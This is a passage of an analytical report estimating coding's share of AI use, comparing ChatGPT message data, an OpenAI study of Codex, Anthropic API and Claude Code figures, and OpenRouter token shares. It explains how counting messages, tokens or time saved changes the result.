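The 2025 study and OpenAI Signals both cover adults on individual plans who let OpenAI train models on their messages. Including the groups they leave out would raise coding's share in some cases and lower it in others. The effects below are inferences, because OpenAI hasn't published topic shares for most of these groups.

| Left out | Likely effect on coding's measured share | Reason |
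|---|---|---|
| Company plans | Too low | Work messages are more often technical |
| Codex | Too low, mainly in 2026 | Software is its main use |
| API | Probably too low | Many coding tools run through it, but so do other kinds of software |
| People who opted out of training | Perhaps slightly too low | Confidential code is a good reason to opt out |
| Education plans | Unclear | Students write code, but also essays |
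| Under-18s | Unclear | Some learn programming, but many have other homework |
| Logged-out users | Perhaps slightly too high | Signing in matters less for a quick question than for a long project |

The figures exclude company plans, but adding them might not change the result much. Even among work messages on individual plans, Technical Help made up only about 10%. Suppose company users sent one message for every four on individual plans, and 10% of theirs were also technical. Technical Help's overall share would rise only from 5% to 6%, and at that rate it could not exceed 10% however many messages company users sent. They may well ask for technical help more often than people who use individual plans for work, particularly at software companies, but the exclusion of company plans doesn't by itself mean that the figures miss a lot of coding.

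Coding agents could make a larger difference, because a single request can set off far more activity than a chat message.

### How much use has moved to Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with ChatGPT among people on individual plans, people on company plans and OpenAI staff. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities. The researchers found that weekly active Codex users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

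The researchers measured use by output tokens, the text that the models generate. The table shows their results for the 28 days before 11 June.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Company plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of users on individual plans used Codex, but their Codex use generated about a sixth of all output. The average Codex user must have generated at least 20 times as much text in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figures leave out all of this Codex activity, although they describe quite well what the other 99% of users do.

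Even among engineers, Codex's share of output depends on how the researchers calculate it. Codex generated 88.3% of the combined output of engineers on company plans, but on average only 26.8% of each engineer's output. Most of the gap comes from engineers who don't use Codex, since each of them counts as zero in the average but adds little to the group's total. The 88.3% figure doesn't show that the typical engineer had given up ChatGPT.

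These shares also cover only OpenAI's products. An engineer who codes with Claude Code and writes emails with ChatGPT has a Codex share of zero, so the study can't show how much coding has moved from ChatGPT to competitors. OpenAI's staff are also unrepresentative of other users because they have unlimited use of the tool, training, and colleagues who build it.

### How much Codex use is coding?

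But Codex is no longer just for programming. Johnston and colleagues describe people using it to draft documents, analyze data and coordinate communication. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on individual plans and 189-fold on company plans between August 2025 and early June 2026. The number of developers grew more slowly.

But such large multiples partly reflect a tiny starting point. To identify developers, Johnston and colleagues had a model label each request, then gave each person their most frequent label over 30 days. Their detailed categories add up to a developer share that was still about 59% of Codex users on individual plans and about 68% on company plans. Software work was also the largest part of what people asked Codex to do in all three groups. It included running and testing software and understanding existing code, as well as writing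 new code.

A "non-developer" in this study can still ask for code, as long as most of their requests are about something else. Within OpenAI, more than a quarter of the Codex output for staff in business functions was engineering or coding. Counting all Codex use as coding would therefore overstate the amount of coding, but excluding everyone the study labels a non-developer would understate it.

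### Coding through the API

Computer and mathematical tasks make up a modestly larger share of Anthropic's API traffic than of conversations on its chatbot, Claude.ai. In August 2025 the shares were 44% and 36%, according to Appel, McCrory and colleagues.

By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API traffic it sampled. Claude Code breaks a coding job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. A request to fix one bug might produce a call to find the file, another to change it and several more to run tests. Coding's share of API calls can therefore rise because an agent takes more steps, even if people give it no more jobs.

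Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for Anthropic's *Agentic Coding and Persistent Returns to Expertise* (2026). Their sample comes entirely from a coding tool, so it can't show how common coding is, but the study helps explain how agents differ from chatbots. They argue that people move from getting help to delegating work, which makes supervising the work, checking the results and knowing the subject more important.

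The largest published coding share comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives people access to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The early figure is less reliable because, according to the paper, consistent topic labels became available only in May.

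OpenRouter's users are not typical AI users. The service mainly suits people who want to choose between models or connect them to their own software, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that its users lean toward developers. The topic figures come from about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who agreed to share data in return for lower prices. Role-play used nearly as many tokens as programming, which also suggests that this group differs from ChatGPT's users.

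A Google classifier labeled each prompt from at most its first 1,000 characters, so if a coding tool put a long set of standing instructions first, the label could reflect those instructions instead of the user's request. The researchers also left prompts that fit no main category out of most analyses, which raises the shares of the remaining categories in those analyses.

In the study, programming made up 29% of the tokens that OpenAI's models processed through OpenRouter by late 2025, and a separate technology category made up another 29%. People therefore seem to use OpenAI's models for programming far more through OpenRouter than through ChatGPT, though part of the gap comes from measuring OpenRouter use in tokens and ChatGPT use in messages.

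### Why the unit changes the answer

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming accounts for half of all tokens and each programming request uses three to four times as many tokens as any other request, programming makes up only a fifth to a quarter of requests. Those requests include automatic steps by agents, so programming's share of the jobs people started could be lower still.

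Most of OpenRouter's tokens are also input. The average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, and programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens because they included existing code. The Codex study counts only output tokens, so its 16.5% and OpenRouter's 50% measure different things.

Codex's 16.5% also can't be added to the 4.6% of ChatGPT messages that Signals classified as Technical Help in September 2026, because the 16.5% is a share of the text generated by both products, while the 4.6% is a share of messages sent to ChatGPT alone.

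A combined estimate needs two more numbers, which OpenAI has not published for individual users: how much of Codex's output is coding, and how much of ChatGPT's output is technical help. The calculation would be:

(16.5% × coding's share of Codex output) + (83.5% × technical help's share of ChatGPT output)

The table shows the result under different assumptions. It uses September's 4.6% for June, and it counts all technical help as coding, which makes the results somewhat too high.

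| Coding's share of Codex output | ChatGPT's technical answers are as long as others | ChatGPT's technical answers are three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 19% | 25% |

Coding would then account for roughly a seventh to a quarter of the text that OpenAI's products generate for individual users, several times its share of ChatGPT messages. The share would probably be higher for company plans, since Codex already generates most of their output.

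Measuring the human work involved could raise coding's share further. Suppose a person asks ChatGPT 19 everyday questions in a day, and each 300-token answer saves three minutes. The same person gives Codex one programming job, which produces 15,000 tokens and would have taken a programmer eight hours. Coding is then 5% of the requests, 72% of the output and 89% of the time saved. A count of users would show one for ChatGPT and one for Codex.

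Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that a small sample of individual users gave Codex. The share of users who made at least one request that would take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Most requests could still be small, since a single large one is enough for a user to be counted. The researchers suggest that counts of users, chats and messages may become less informative as agents spread.

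On OpenRouter, programming used the most tokens, but its price per token was only about the median, while technology cost far more per token than any other category. Technology therefore accounts for a larger share of spending than of tokens.

None of these units measures how useful the work is. Among OpenAI's legal staff, median monthly output from Codex and ChatGPT grew 13-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but they are unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work. Software has a similar problem, because people still have to review, test and release what an agent writes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large productivity gains on individual coding tasks led to much smaller gains in released software. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app usage didn't increase.
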